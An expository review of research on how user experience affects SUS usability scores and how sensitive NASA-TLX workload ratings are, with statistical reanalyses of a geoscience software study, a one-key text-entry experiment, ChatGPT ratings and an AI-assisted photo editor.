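Scores rose with experience, F(2, 256) = 15.98, p < 0.001, and experience accounted for 11% of the variation. Extensive users scored the products 9.85 points higher than newcomers (95% confidence interval 5.6 to 14.1) and 6.62 points higher than people with limited experience (2.1 to 11.1). The 3.24 points between limited users and newcomers were not significant. (The published table has the labels of the two larger differences the wrong way round. The three figures only add up if 9.85 is the gap between the extensive users and the newcomers.)

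The standard errors imply that scores within each experience band had a standard deviation of about 12 points. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen extensive user would give a higher score than a randomly chosen newcomer about 72% of the time. The average rises considerably with experience, but many newcomers still rated the software higher than many extensive users did.

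McLellan and colleagues conclude that the effect holds regardless of the product, based on a non-significant interaction between product and experience (p = 0.63). But one of the products had only 72 people spread over three experience bands, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### The size of the effect in other software

The usability researcher Jeff Sauro had already found similar effects in ordinary software and summarised them in *SUStisfied?* (UXPA Magazine, 2011). His website figure comes from more than 1,100 users of 62 sites, and his software figure from 800 users of programs such as Word, Quicken and Photoshop.

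| Software | More experienced group | Less experienced group | How much higher the first group scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoscience products | Extensive experience | Never used before the test | 15–16% |
| Geoscience products | Extensive experience | Limited experience | About 10% |
| Websites | Returning visitors | First-time visitors | 11% |
| Consumer software | More than five years | Three years or less | 11% |

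The 10% in the second row is calculated from the published differences. It is the fairer one to compare with Sauro's software figure, which does not include complete newcomers as a separate group. On that comparison, the effect of experience looks about the same for specialist and consumer software. McLellan and colleagues stress the 15–16%, which makes the effect look larger for specialist products.

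If 9.85 points is 15–16% of the newcomers' average score, that average was between 62 and 66, and the extensive users' average was between 71 and 76. The customary SUS average of 68 lies between the two groups, so whether the products scored above or below average would have depended on which group a company surveyed.

Two equally good products can also get different scores because their users differ in experience. If 80% of the people who rate one product have extensive experience and the rest are newcomers, while the other product has the opposite mix, a gap of 9.85 points between the groups will make the first product score almost 6 points higher. An established tool will usually have this advantage over a new one. Lewis (2018), in *The System Usability Scale*, lists five studies, including McLellan's, in which scores varied with experience, and advises researchers to track and control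 for it when comparing products.

### Practice, departures and liking what one knows

The simplest explanation is practice. As people learn where the commands are and make fewer mistakes, they find the system easier to use and rate it higher. If this is right, the higher score is accurate, and newcomers' scores should rise to match it in time.

Dissatisfied users may also have stopped using the software, leaving only the more satisfied ones in the experienced group, an effect called survivorship bias. Suppose ten people start using a program, and five score it at 80 and five at 50, for an average of 65. If four of the people who scored it at 50 stop using it, the average among the remaining six is 75. The average has risen by 10 points, which equals the gap in the geoscience data, even though nobody has changed their mind.

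People may also come to like a program because they know it, even if it has not become easier for them to use. Someone who has spent years mastering a difficult program may be fond of it or no longer notice its faults, and so could score it higher than a rival that is easier to use.

McLellan's design can't separate these explanations. Each person rated one product once, so the study couldn't show whether anyone's score rose with experience, and people who had given up on the software were unlikely to be in the sample. The published results don't include task times or error counts, which would have shown whether the veterans found the work easier. The products were also new versions of existing software. Extensive users knew the old version, and some of their approval may have been for the improvements.

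Survivorship bias is perhaps less likely here than elsewhere, because a specialist may have to use whatever software the employer has bought, while a visitor can leave a bad website in seconds. The effect was not clearly larger for websites than for geoscience software, as it should have been if departures explained most of it. This is weak evidence, since the groups in the two datasets don't match.

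There is somewhat better evidence for an effect of practice. McLellan and colleagues cite an eight-week study by Mendoza and Novick, who found that users' frustration fell as their proficiency rose. The study followed the same people over time, which is the right approach, but frustration is only part of what SUS covers. In UXPA Magazine, Sauro describes an analysis of 224 users of five popular websites. Less experienced users who attempted a difficult task gave SUS scores almost 20% lower than those who attempted no task, while experienced users' scores didn't change. Perhaps experienced users didn't find the task difficult, or perhaps they rated their whole history with the site, so one bad session made little difference. Either way, choosing hard tasks will widen the gap between novices' and experts' SUS scores.

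If veterans rate the software higher because practice has made it easier for them to use, adjusting the scores for experience removes a real benefit, and a buyer who plans to use a tool for ten years should care most about the veterans' ratings. If the cause is survivorship, meaning that people who hated the tool left, the veterans' ratings are a poor forecast for new recruits, some of whom will hate it just as much.

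*Assessing user satisfaction in the era of user experience* (Borsci, Federici and colleagues, 2015) reports two studies that varied how long people used a website before they completed SUS and two shorter usability questionnaires. Interaction time significantly affected the scores on all three. Because the researchers set the amount of use, the result can't simply come from satisfied people choosing to stay longer. It could still come from practice or growing familiarity, and using a website in a study is very different from years of professional use.

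### One scale or two

Borsci and colleagues also found that SUS had one dimension among people with little experience of the site and two among people with more. When a scale has one dimension, a person who rates one statement favourably tends to rate all the others favourably, so a single number summarises the answers well. When it has two, the statements form two clusters, and a person can score high on one and low on the other.

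Lewis and Sauro had proposed two such clusters in 2009. Statements 4 and 10, about needing technical help and having to learn a lot, formed a "learnability" scale, and the other eight formed a "usability" scale. Scores on the two scales might diverge with experience, because a newcomer who is struggling will probably call the system both hard to learn and hard to use, while a veteran can remember a difficult first month and still find the system pleasant now. In the geoscience data, statements 4 and 10 had the lowest scores of the ten, and McLellan and colleagues favoured reporting them separately.

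Later research weakened the case for scoring learnability separately. Lewis and Sauro (2017), in *Revisiting the Factor Structure of the System Usability Scale*, pooled 9,156 questionnaires from 112 industrial studies and compared three ways of grouping the statements. On an index where 0.90 or more indicates a good fit, a single scale scored 0.80, the usability and learnability split 0.84, and a split between favourably and unfavourably worded statements 0.96. They concluded that the two dimensions are mostly a by-product of the wording and withdrew their advice to calculate a separate learnability score.

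Some of the wording effect may come from mistakes. McLellan and colleagues judged that 11% of their questionnaires probably contained errors, and they contacted users whose scores looked odd. One user had praised the product but scored it far below everyone else because they had answered as if all ten statements were favourable. This mistake lowers a satisfied user's score from 75 to 50 if they tick 4 for every statement.

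Lewis and Sauro recommend treating SUS as a single scale because a split by wording is of no practical interest, even though the single scale had the worst fit of the three models. They didn't divide the 9,156 questionnaires by experience, so they couldn't directly test whether the structure changes as people learn a system. They report that Lewis, Utesch and Maher looked for that change in 2015 and didn't find it. There is now one result on each side, so the question remains open.

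### What a fair comparison of groups requires

The dispute matters because subtracting the novices' average score from the experts' assumes measurement invariance, meaning that the questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. Measurement invariance has three parts, each building on the one before.

First, the statements must cluster in the same way in each group (configural invariance). If Borsci and colleagues are right, SUS does not meet this condition. A novice's score of 70 would then summarise one opinion, while an expert's 70 would combine two, such as a high opinion of the system in daily use and a low opinion of how easy it was to learn. Another expert could reach 70 with the reverse. A higher score from experts would therefore not mean that they rated the system higher on any single quantity.

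If the clusters do match, the next part concerns how strongly each answer responds to perceived usability. Cheung (2025), in *Measurement Invariance*, sets out the algebra for a group's average answer to one statement:

average answer = intercept + loading × average perceived usability

The loading is the amount by which the answer rises when perceived usability rises by one unit. The intercept is the answer to expect when perceived usability is at zero on whatever scale the researcher has chosen, so it captures any general tendency to answer that statement high or low. Equal loadings in the two groups give metric invariance. The difference between the groups' average answers is then:

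(experts' intercept − novices' intercept) + loading × (experts' perceived usability − novices' perceived usability)

Only the second term is about usability. The first is zero when the intercepts are also equal, a condition called scalar invariance. Without scalar invariance, the groups can have different scores even if they have the same opinion of the system.

Suppose veterans and newcomers find a program equally usable, but the veterans have forgotten how much they had to learn (statement 10) and underestimate how long other people would take (statement 7). If they therefore answer each of these two statements one step more favourably, their SUS score rises by 2 × 2.5 = 5 points, about half of the 9.85-point gap in the geoscience data. McLellan and colleagues don't report a test of invariance, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from such differences in how the groups answer.

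When everyone rates both interfaces, the extra points from unequal intercepts cancel out only if they are the same for both, which they won't be if the experts know only one interface. For example, an expert in the CAD study may have forgotten the effort of learning SolidWorks while still learning AR-CAD.

Differences in loadings between novices and experts don't cancel out. A redesign could improve perceived usability by the same amount for everyone, but raise the score on each of the ten items by 0.4 points among novices and 0.2 among experts. The novices' SUS score would then rise by 10 points and the experts' by 5. This would look like a skill-by-interface interaction, and a researcher would probably report that the redesign mainly helped beginners, even though it helped both groups equally.

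Research by Karapanos, described in *Positive User Experience over Product Usage Life Cycle*, gives reason to expect such shifts. People new to a product concentrated on its usability and how stimulating it looked, and their concerns changed after they had used it for some time.

### Professional testers who gave lower scores

One set of experiments appears to contradict the rest. In *Usability Evaluations Employing Online Panels Are Not Bias-Free*, Maggi, Mastrangelo and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate a tourist website for the Italian region of Umbria. "Professional respondents", who had taken part in at least 30 online studies, gave lower SUS scores than people who had just joined the same testing platform and had never taken part in one. This happened in an experiment with 40 people and again in one with 80, where the gap was about half a standard deviation, estimated from the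 test statistic.

These professionals had experience evaluating websites but not using this one, and they had no particular skill in tourism. In the larger experiment, they spent about as long on the tasks as the beginners did and visited about as many pages, so they hadn't got to know the site any better. They had practice in finding faults, and the platform pays its members for each bug they report. So the result doesn't conflict with McLellan's, but it means that "experienced users" can score a product higher or lower depending on what they have experience of.

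The same experiments show a possible sign of the usual familiarity effect. Half the participants hunted for bugs, while the others did ordinary tasks such as finding accommodation. The bug hunters took longer, visited more pages and gave higher SUS scores, whether or not they were professionals. Maggi and colleagues suggest that the bug hunters had become more familiar with the site. They also note that bug hunters had no goal of their own that they could fail to reach, which could equally explain the higher scores.

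A third experiment added 18 people from outside the platform. Their SUS scores were lower than those of the platform's beginners and similar to those of the professionals. The paper's conclusion states that the outsiders' ratings didn't differ significantly from the beginners', but their SUS scores did. The outsiders completed fewer tasks and found them harder, while the professionals did as well as the beginners. So the outsiders probably gave low scores because they had trouble with the site, and the professionals because they were good at spotting its flaws. A designer couldn't distinguish these causes from the two averages alone.

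### Frequent users of ChatGPT

Swacha, Radliński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effect of Sample Size and Respondent Characteristics on Usability Measurement*, looked for the experience effect in ratings of an AI assistant. In April 2025 they surveyed students at four universities in Poland, Portugal and Germany, most of them in computer science. After removing careless answers and people who had never used ChatGPT, they had 231 responses with an average SUS score of 75.67. Their version of SUS worded all ten statements favourably, so people could not forget to reverse their answers.

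| Characteristic | Rank correlation with SUS |
|---|---|
| How often the student used ChatGPT | 0.410 |
| How well the student knew ChatGPT | 0.279 |
| How well the student knew alternatives to it | 0.208 |

All three correlations are positive and statistically significant. The last, for knowledge of alternatives, could be due to ChatGPT use, because students who know several AI assistants probably also use ChatGPT more, and Swacha and colleagues tested each characteristic separately. Among students who use ChatGPT equally often, knowledge of alternatives might have no effect, or a negative one if it makes them harder to please.

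They write that knowing the software had almost twice as strong an effect as in McLellan's study, but they don't explain how they compared the two. By one rough measure, the effect was weaker. Squaring their correlation of 0.279 gives about 8% of the variation in ranks, while experience explained 11% of the variation in scores among the geoscience users. They also describe their study as the first to consider frequency of use, although Borsci and colleagues had varied interaction time ten years earlier.

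Frequency of use had the strongest relationship with SUS, but it is also the characteristic for which cause and effect are hardest to separate, because students who find ChatGPT easy and satisfactory will use it more often. Students can also stop using it whenever they like, and only a handful of those surveyed said they barely used it, so survivorship is a more serious concern here than with software an employer has chosen. With no set task, each student rated ChatGPT on whatever they used it for, and daily users may give it different work from those who try it once a month.

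Swacha and colleagues collected average SUS scores for ChatGPT from seven earlier studies. The lowest was 64.5, from 194 people in Saudi Arabia who asked it clinical questions, and the highest was 87.5, from ten people in China who used it for environmental education. University students in Indonesia gave it an average of 67.4, about 8 points below the new figure. Swacha and colleagues suggest that the Indonesian students may have used ChatGPT less often, but the Indonesian study didn't record how often they used it.

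## A text-entry test in which the harder task was not rated harder

Experience with a product can raise its SUS score even when the product stays the same. Babaei and colleagues found the reverse problem with NASA-TLX. They made a typing task harder, and the workload ratings hardly changed. People who did the harder version rated its workload 48 out of 100 on average, while those who did the easier version rated theirs 52. The researchers concluded that NASA-TLX may not be sensitive enough for ordinary interface research. Their result is a serious warning, but the study's design could have hidden a real difference in workload, and it isn't clear how much harder the task became.

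### Typing with one key

Babaei and colleagues needed a text-entry method that nobody already knew, so they chose the Scanning Ambiguous Keyboard, on which people type with only the space bar. The screen shows three tiles for the letters A to H, I to P and Q to Z, and a fourth for a space. The tiles light up in turn, and the user presses the bar when the right one is lit. To type "the", a user picks the third tile for T and then the first tile twice, for H and E. Each letter tile stands for at least eight letters, so the program lists the most common words that fit the sequence. The user picks the space tile to move to this list, where the words also light up in turn, and presses the bar at "the".

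Each tile stayed lit for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard version. Each participant did two rounds at a single speed. Before typing in each round, they did a memory task called dual N-back, which involves following a stream of sounds and a stream of images and responding when an item matches the one N steps earlier. N was 1 in one round and a much harder 3 in the other.

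After typing, participants filled in raw TLX and a second workload questionnaire, the Multiple Resources Questionnaire (MRQ), with instructions to rate only the typing. The MRQ is based on the theory that people have separate pools of attention, which would explain why a driver can listen to directions more easily than read them. People rate how heavily the task used each of 17 resources, such as short-term memory, word recognition or the voice, from 0 (no use) to 4 (extreme use).

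The researchers recruited people online and analysed data from 98 of them.

| Measure | Easy version | Hard version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan steps per character | 5.64 | 11.81 | Below 0.0001 |
| Mean raw TLX, 0 to 100 | 52 | 48 | 0.19 |
| Mean MRQ, 0 to 4 | 1.42 | 1.56 | 0.17 |

### Twice the steps at twice the speed

Babaei and colleagues take the doubling of scan steps as confirmation that the hard version was harder. But each of those steps took half as long, so the time per character was almost the same:

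Easy: 5.64 steps × 1 second = 5.6 seconds

Hard: 11.81 steps × 0.5 seconds = 5.9 seconds

At five characters to a word, both come to about two words per minute. If people need five or six seconds to find and select a letter at either speed, doubling the speed will double the number of tiles that light up in that time. Most of the difference in steps could therefore come from how fast the tiles change.

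The hard version was still harder in that participants must have missed more tiles. Someone who never missed a tile would need the same number of steps at either speed, and so would type twice as fast on the fast keyboard, but the participants did not. MacKenzie and Felzer, who developed the keyboard, had also found more errors when tiles stayed lit for 0.8 seconds or less. However, a missed letter tile came round again after two seconds on the fast keyboard and four on the slow one. Users of the fast keyboard may have felt more hurried, and users of the slow one more irritated by the waiting. In raw TLX, the fast group's higher temporal demand and the slow group's higher frustration could cancel out. This is a guess, because the paper gives only the total scores for the two groups.

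People who couldn't keep up may also have left. Only 100 of the 188 people who started the experiment finished it, and failing an attention check ended the session. If more people dropped out of the hard version, those who remained would have been unusually good at it, and the groups would no longer have been comparable despite random assignment. Babaei and colleagues don't report how many people dropped out of each version.

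### What two groups of 49 could detect

The researchers acknowledge that their experiment may have lacked statistical power. Assuming 49 people per group, and using the published standard deviations of 21 for the hard version and 14 for the easy one, it had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of:

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(21² ÷ 49 + 14² ÷ 49) = 2.8 × 3.6 ≈ 10 points

The easiest and hardest versions of NASA's POPCORN simulation were 26 points apart, so a contrast as strong as that would have shown up easily. The gap between AR-CAD and SolidWorks was equivalent to only 3 points, and a real difference of that size would usually have gone unnoticed. (The standard deviations are themselves doubtful. Two equal groups with values of 21 and 14 would have a combined value of about 18, but the paper gives 13 to 14 for all participants in each round. If 14 is right for both groups, the detectable gap falls to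 8 points.)

Low power doesn't fully explain the result, though, because the hard version got the lower ratings. The 95% confidence interval for its average rating minus that of the easy version is:

−4 ± 1.98 × 3.6 = roughly −11 to +3

So the data are hard to reconcile with a rise of more than about 3 points in the ratings. A larger sample would have narrowed the interval but probably wouldn't have revealed a large rise.

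The published p-value is also probably too low, because everyone rated the typing twice and the test evidently treated the two ratings as if they came from different people. The test statistic was 5,054, but the ranks from 1 to 98 add up to only 4,851. Counting each person once would further weaken the evidence for any difference between the groups.

Babaei and colleagues point out that their sample was much larger than in most quantitative CHI studies, which average about 20 people. But they also note that researchers comparing interaction techniques typically have each participant try two to five of them. That design gets much more information from each person. If all 98 people had used both speeds, and their two ratings had correlated at 0.5, the smallest detectable gap would have been about 5 points instead of 10. If the correlation had been 0.83, as Hart and Staveland found when people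 rated the same tasks again, the gap would have been about 3 points.

### Private standards of comparison

A person who rates a task at 50 has to judge it against something, and the form doesn't specify what. If each person has a fixed tendency to rate high or low, random assignment will spread those tendencies over both groups. They then add only noise, which the calculation above already includes.

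A standard that depends on the task itself causes more trouble. Babaei and colleagues deliberately chose a keyboard that was new to every participant, so each person knew only the version they had just used. Suppose people would rate the fast version 60 and the slow one 45 if they all used the same standard, but would rate either one 50 with nothing to compare it with. The two groups would then give the same average rating, however many people took part. The researchers mention the lack of a reference task as a possible reason for their result.

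Now suppose the same people use both versions. Those who start with the fast one rate it at 50 and then rate the slow one at 35, because the slow one is 15 points easier. Those who start with the slow one rate it at 50 and then rate the fast one at 65. The averages are 57.5 for fast and 42.5 for slow, so the gap of 15 reappears. A researcher who looked only at the first ratings would see no difference.

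The subtraction works if people keep the same standard for both ratings, and evidence on whether they do is mixed. *The Effect of Previous Levels of Workload in a Simulated Flight Task* (Fischer, 1995) describes an experiment by Hancock and co-authors in which people rated a medium-difficulty tracking task higher after an easy version and lower after a hard one. A study by Moroney and co-authors found no such effect in a simulated flight. In Fischer's own experiment, people flew a simulated Cessna in crosswinds of different strengths, and the difficulty of one flight had no significant effect on how they rated the next. Each of the three studies had only 12 participants, so the two null results don't rule out a fairly large effect.

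The text-entry experiment used a memory task to test for a similar carry-over. The mean raw TLX score for typing was 49.9 after the easy memory task and 50.6 after the hard one, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.49). This suggests that strain from one task does not affect the ratings of the next, but Babaei and colleagues note that a questionnaire with low sensitivity would produce the same result.

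The paper also describes the result as test-retest stability, which overstates it. People answering at random would also produce nearly equal averages in both rounds. Test-retest stability usually means that the people who give high ratings in one round also give high ratings in the other, and the paper doesn't report that correlation.

More recently, Li asked 96 people online how they had arrived at their raw TLX ratings for memory tasks. Many said they had compared tasks or tried to keep their answers consistent. When the form showed people their previous answer, they found rating easier, but the difference between the easy and the harder task seemed to shrink slightly. Seeing the first rating can therefore make the second one closer to it.

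Researchers can't randomly assign people to be novices or experts, and the experience that makes experts more skilled probably also changes the standard by which they judge workload. A programmer who has spent years fixing other people's code may rate an hour of checking an AI's work at 35 because she has done much harder work. A student who finds it equally taxing may rate it at 60. Recruiting more people would give a more precise estimate of the 25-point gap, but it wouldn't show that the student's workload was heavier.

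Following the student until she becomes an expert would remove the differences between people, but her standard may change as she learns. If her rating falls from 60 to 35 over two years, she may be under less strain, or she may have changed what she counts as a hard hour.

A partial solution is to subtract a baseline from each person's ratings, as researchers normally do with resting heart rate. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, observe that researchers rarely do this with workload ratings, although people may differ in how demanding they find even a trivial task. Novices and experts could both rate a simple task unrelated to their field, and the researcher could subtract that rating from their others. This would correct for a general habit of rating high or low, but not for a standard that people apply only to their own kind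 of work, which is the standard that expertise is most likely to change.

### Weak agreement with MRQ and with typing speed

If two questionnaires measure the same thing, people who score high on one should also score high on the other (convergent validity). Raw TLX and MRQ scores had a rank correlation of only 0.23. In a factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that rise and fall together, the NASA-TLX subscales were associated with one factor and the MRQ items with the other four. Babaei and colleagues infer that the two questionnaires probably measure different things.

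Random error in the answers doesn't account for the low correlation. NASA-TLX had an internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.74 and MRQ 0.81, both above the customary minimum of 0.7. Correcting for imperfect consistency raises the correlation only a little:

0.23 ÷ √(0.74 × 0.81) = 0.30

But the disagreement doesn't show which questionnaire is wrong. MRQ's average over 17 items depends heavily on how many resources a task uses. A task that makes extreme use of three resources and no use of the rest scores 12 ÷ 17 = 0.7, while one that makes light use of all 17 scores 1. Typing with the space bar requires close visual attention but no voice, hearing or facial movement, so a person could find it exhausting and still give it a low MRQ score. MRQ also didn't separate the two speeds, although its averages at least differed in the expected direction.

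Typing speed had a correlation of −0.23 with raw TLX, so people who typed faster reported slightly less workload. The two share only about 5% of their variation in ranks, far too little to predict one person's speed from their rating. Such weak correlations are typical. Matthews and colleagues list ten performance measures from studies of demanding tasks, including long vigilance tests and simulated driving, with between 101 and 342 participants each. Overall NASA-TLX scores correlated significantly with only four of the ten measures, and the strongest correlation was −0.35. The performance subscale correlated significantly with seven, so people often had some idea of how well they had done even when their overall workload score barely reflected it.

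These figures support Babaei and colleagues' advice against using NASA-TLX to predict performance. They are weaker evidence that the questionnaire fails to measure workload. Workload in NASA's sense is the burden a task puts on a person, and two people can type equally fast under very different burdens. Hart argues that designers need workload ratings because someone may perform well only through an unacceptable amount of effort.

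### Disagreement over what workload is

Testing whether NASA-TLX measures workload (its construct validity) requires some agreement on what workload is. Matthews and colleagues contrast NASA's definition, which treats workload as a cost to the person doing the task, with one by Wickens and co-authors, which treats it as the relation between the mental resources a task requires and those the person can supply. Costs have no obvious upper limit, but under the second definition a person becomes overloaded when demand exceeds supply. The definitions can also lead to different conclusions about skilled people. If practice lets an expert do a task with a tenth of her capacity, but she puts extra effort into doing it perfectly, her spare capacity suggests a low workload while her effort suggests a higher one.

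Researchers also disagree about whether workload is a real state that different instruments detect or only a convenient name for what each instrument records. If it is a real state, ratings, heart rate and reaction times on a second task should rise and fall together, but they often don't. Matthews and colleagues describe four simulation studies in which harder conditions always raised people's ratings, but the changes in brain and heart measurements differed between kinds of work. They report somewhat better agreement among measures when researchers track the same person across conditions, which is a further argument for within-person comparisons.

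If workload is only a name for a score, a weak correlation between NASA-TLX and MRQ doesn't mean either is flawed, but researchers can't treat the two scores as interchangeable. Babaei and colleagues examined 75 CHI papers and found 22 terms for what NASA-TLX measured, including cognitive load, effort and difficulty. A paper that reports lower "cognitive load" may be relying only on an average score that includes physical demand and frustration.

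Critics have also questioned whether individual subscales have a fixed meaning. Babaei and colleagues cite McKendrick and Cherry, who used a spatial memory task to examine the claim that NASA-TLX measures how difficult people think a task is rather than their mental workload. NASA-TLX failed their test of construct validity, and the interpretation of each subscale varied between participants. This is a deeper problem than people rating against different personal standards. People with different standards can still agree on what "effort" means, so the difference between two of a person's ratings is still a difference in effort. But if one person uses the scale for concentration and another for tedium, changes in their ratings measure different things. McKendrick and Cherry used only one simple task, so their results don't show how serious the problem is in design or programming.

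### Popularity, layout and rounding

*Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* (de Winter, 2014) attributes the questionnaire's dominance to a "Matthew effect", in which whatever is already popular attracts more users. Google Scholar results mentioning NASA-TLX rose from 49 for 1985–88 to 2,966 for 2009–12. In the later period, the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique, a rival from the same era, had 219 and the Multiple Resources Questionnaire had 37. If steady improvement had made NASA-TLX popular, NASA or its users would presumably have fixed its known faults, but de Winter found that several had persisted since 1986, including inconsistent labels at the ends of the scales and the dispute over weighting. He adds that he is not criticizing NASA-TLX as such, since it came out of extensive research and its scores are related to other variables.

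One of these faults comes from rounding. The paper form has 21 ticks, five points apart, and under NASA's instructions researchers round any mark between two ticks up to the next one. De Winter notes that people tend to mark between the ticks. If their marks are spread evenly across the gaps, rounding up adds 2.5 points on average, so researchers who follow the instructions will report higher workload than those who record the exact positions.

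*Design Matters* (2025) reports that scale design and the rounding of ratings both alter NASA-TLX results. Taylor likewise found that the response format and rounding significantly changed the distribution of ratings, and that the format may affect which comparisons are significant. Her thesis also confirmed that the reversed performance scale leads people to give answers they don't intend. Using the same form and rounding rule for every interface removes much of the problem within a study, but the published report should include the exact layout so that others can repeat the study.

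### Hart's case for the questionnaire

The main reply to such results comes from Hart's survey of 550 studies, written long before the text-entry experiment. She describes NASA-TLX as fairly easy to use and "reliably sensitive to experimentally important manipulations" over 20 years, in settings from cockpits to operating rooms. One experiment with an unusual keyboard can't outweigh that record, and Babaei and colleagues agree that a single study can't invalidate a questionnaire. Ratings also fell by 14 points when people moved from the desktop to the headset in the galaxy study, and they differed between control methods in the robot-swarm experiment discussed later.

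The survey is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Hart reviewed as many articles as she had time for, and she says they weren't a random sample. Journals also tend to publish studies that found differences, so experiments in which the ratings didn't change are probably under-represented. She also acknowledges that when ratings stay the same, it is almost impossible to know whether the questionnaire missed a change in workload or there was none. That uncertainty applies to the text-entry experiment, where typing took about the same time at both speeds.

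The two sides also disagree about the practical value of the subscales. Hart says they help designers locate the source of a problem, and considers this one of the questionnaire's continuing strengths. Babaei and colleagues ask what a designer should change after learning that frustration was the main source of workload. The CAD study supports both views. The frustration ratings were a useful sign of trouble with SolidWorks, but the researchers had to watch and listen to people to learn that the menus were a cause.

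## AI assistants rated by users of differing expertise

In the text-entry test, workload ratings barely differed between two speeds of the same keyboard. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (Amin, Dutoit and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for an AI tool. Twelve people edited photographs with and without controls that an AI proposed. Eleven preferred the AI version and nobody preferred the other, yet neither SUS nor overall NASA-TLX scores differed significantly. Six participants were professionals and six had intermediate skill, so the study is also a small test of whether the AI helped one group more.

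### An image editor that proposes its own controls

The researchers' AI photo editor, Atelier, responds to a request such as "make the leaves pop" with a set of sliders. Many AI editors would return a finished picture, and a user who disliked it would have to reword the request and try again. In Atelier, a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, first describes the photograph's main objects, colours and lighting. It then chooses operations from a fixed list of editing tools, such as contrast and white balance, and a second call to the same model sets their starting values. Ordinary graphics code applies the values, so a setting has the same effect whether the AI or the user chose it.

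Each proposal has a main slider that leaves the photograph unchanged at 0 and applies the AI's values at 100. In one example, moving a slider called "Leaf contrast" from 100 to 128 raises the contrast setting from 20 to 49 and lowers the blacks from −12 to −44. The user can open the proposal and change any setting by hand, after which the main slider no longer changes that setting. She can also dismiss the proposal, or ask the AI to suggest an edit without giving it a goal.

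The comparison version lacked only the proposals. It had the same canvas, manual tools and AI features for selecting objects and filling in new content. This is a cleaner comparison than the one between AR-CAD and SolidWorks, because the two versions shared one interface and neither group had years of practice with either. However, because the full version only added proposals, anyone who liked even a few of them had little reason to prefer working without them.

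Participants rated their own skill, and the labels are rough. The intermediates included a photographer and a freelance creative director, while two of the professionals edited only monthly. Each person edited two photographs that the researchers had altered, making a boat too dark and cold and a fairground sign too bright and warm. Participants restored the natural look, adjusted the main subject without changing the background, and then gave the photograph any style they liked. They had 20 minutes per photograph and used a different version of Atelier for each, in varying order. After each photograph they filled in SUS, raw TLX and other questionnaires, and at the end they compared the two versions directly.

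### A strong preference without a significant difference in scores

| Measure | With AI proposals | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall raw TLX, 1 to 7 | 2.40 | 2.82 | 0.130 |
| Mental demand, 1 to 7 | 2.67 | 3.42 | 0.191 |
| Felt in control, 1 to 7 | 5.25 | 5.83 | 0.046 |
| Exploration, out of 20 | 16.58 | 13.75 | 0.024 |
| Enjoyment, out of 20 | 17.25 | 15.58 | 0.049 |
| Minutes per photograph | 16.57 | 16.82 | 0.791 |
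| Manual changes per minute | 26.15 | 10.98 | 0.001 |

The difference in workload was not negligible. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, a gap of 0.42 points is equivalent to 7 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 16 points lower with the AI to 2 points higher. The published interval implies that the 12 individual differences had a standard deviation of about 0.88. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.42, the study would have needed:

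(2.8 × 0.88 ÷ 0.42)² ≈ 35 people

With three times as many participants, the same average gap would probably have been statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that NASA-TLX is insensitive to the AI proposals.

Neither questionnaire measures preference well, and a larger sample wouldn't have changed that. NASA-TLX has no item about preference, and only the first SUS statement, about wanting to use the system often, comes close to one. If all 12 people had rated that statement one point higher for the AI version, the average SUS score would have risen by only 2.5 points.

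People mostly gave reasons to do with finding and trying things. One was glad not to "search through 400 sliders". Another learned from a suggestion that adding orange makes water look more natural, which he doubted he would have worked out himself. He estimated that only 50 or 60 percent of the suggestions were right, but didn't mind while he was exploring. These comments fit the exploration and enjoyment ratings in the table better than they fit the workload scores. Those ratings come from the Creativity Support Index, a questionnaire about how well a tool supports creative work.

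Neither questionnaire measures whether people feel in control. Amin and colleagues asked about this separately, and the average was lower with the AI. The p-value of 0.046 overstates the evidence, because this was one of five questions about control, and multiplying by five to correct for that gives 0.23. However, three of the other four answers were also less favourable to the AI version, and the fourth was tied. In the final comparison, six people felt more in control without the proposals, three felt more in control with them, and three saw no difference. A split at least that wide would happen by chance about half the time, while the split of eleven to none on overall preference would happen by chance about once in a thousand studies.

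The loss of control, if real, needs explaining because participants could change or reject everything the AI proposed. Amin and colleagues suggest that participants could adjust a proposal but had little control over how the AI interpreted their request and which sliders it offered. One person turned a slider all the way up and still found the effect too weak. Another asked for a green boat and couldn't get one. A few also felt steered by the suggestions.

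These results are a good reason to measure preference and felt control separately. Atelier is a control interface, but a designer who looked only at preference would have no reason to change how Atelier chooses the sliders. Averaging the two measures into one satisfaction score would be just as unhelpful, because a gain in one could hide a loss in the other.

People made more than twice as many manual changes per minute with the AI, although their average effort rating fell from 3.50 to 2.67 (not significantly). Some of this increase in changes comes from the way the software counted if it treated one drag of a main slider as a change to every setting the slider moved. But people also adjusted most of the AI's proposals, accepting only 35% unmodified on average. Moving sliders to see what happens may feel easier than searching a menu for the right tool, even when it takes more actions.

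Users may also report lower mental demand because they have come to rely on the AI, which is less welcome. One professional said he got "a little hooked" on the suggestions and "used my brain a little less". NASA-TLX would record this as an improvement, just as it would if the AI had only saved him some searching.

### Mental demand among intermediates and professionals

No overall score showed a significant difference in how the two skill groups responded to the AI, although one subscale did before any statistical correction.

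| Group | Mental demand without AI | With AI | Change | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six intermediates | 4.50 | 2.50 | −2.00 | 3.50 |
| Six professionals | 2.33 | 2.83 | +0.50 | 1.33 |

This looks like a skill-by-interface interaction. To test it, Amin and colleagues compared each intermediate's change in rating with each professional's, for a total of 36 pairs. The intermediate's rating fell further in 32 of them, counting ties as half (p = 0.027).

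They ran the same test on all six subscales, so there were six chances of a lucky result. If the AI affected both groups equally and the subscales were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be:

1 − (1 − 0.027)⁶ ≈ 0.15

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, giving 6 × 0.027 = 0.16, which is no longer significant. The result would have remained significant only if the intermediates' ratings had fallen further in at least 35 of the 36 pairs. The researchers also compared the groups on creativity and usability, so a stricter correction would be defensible. They call the result exploratory and advise caution.

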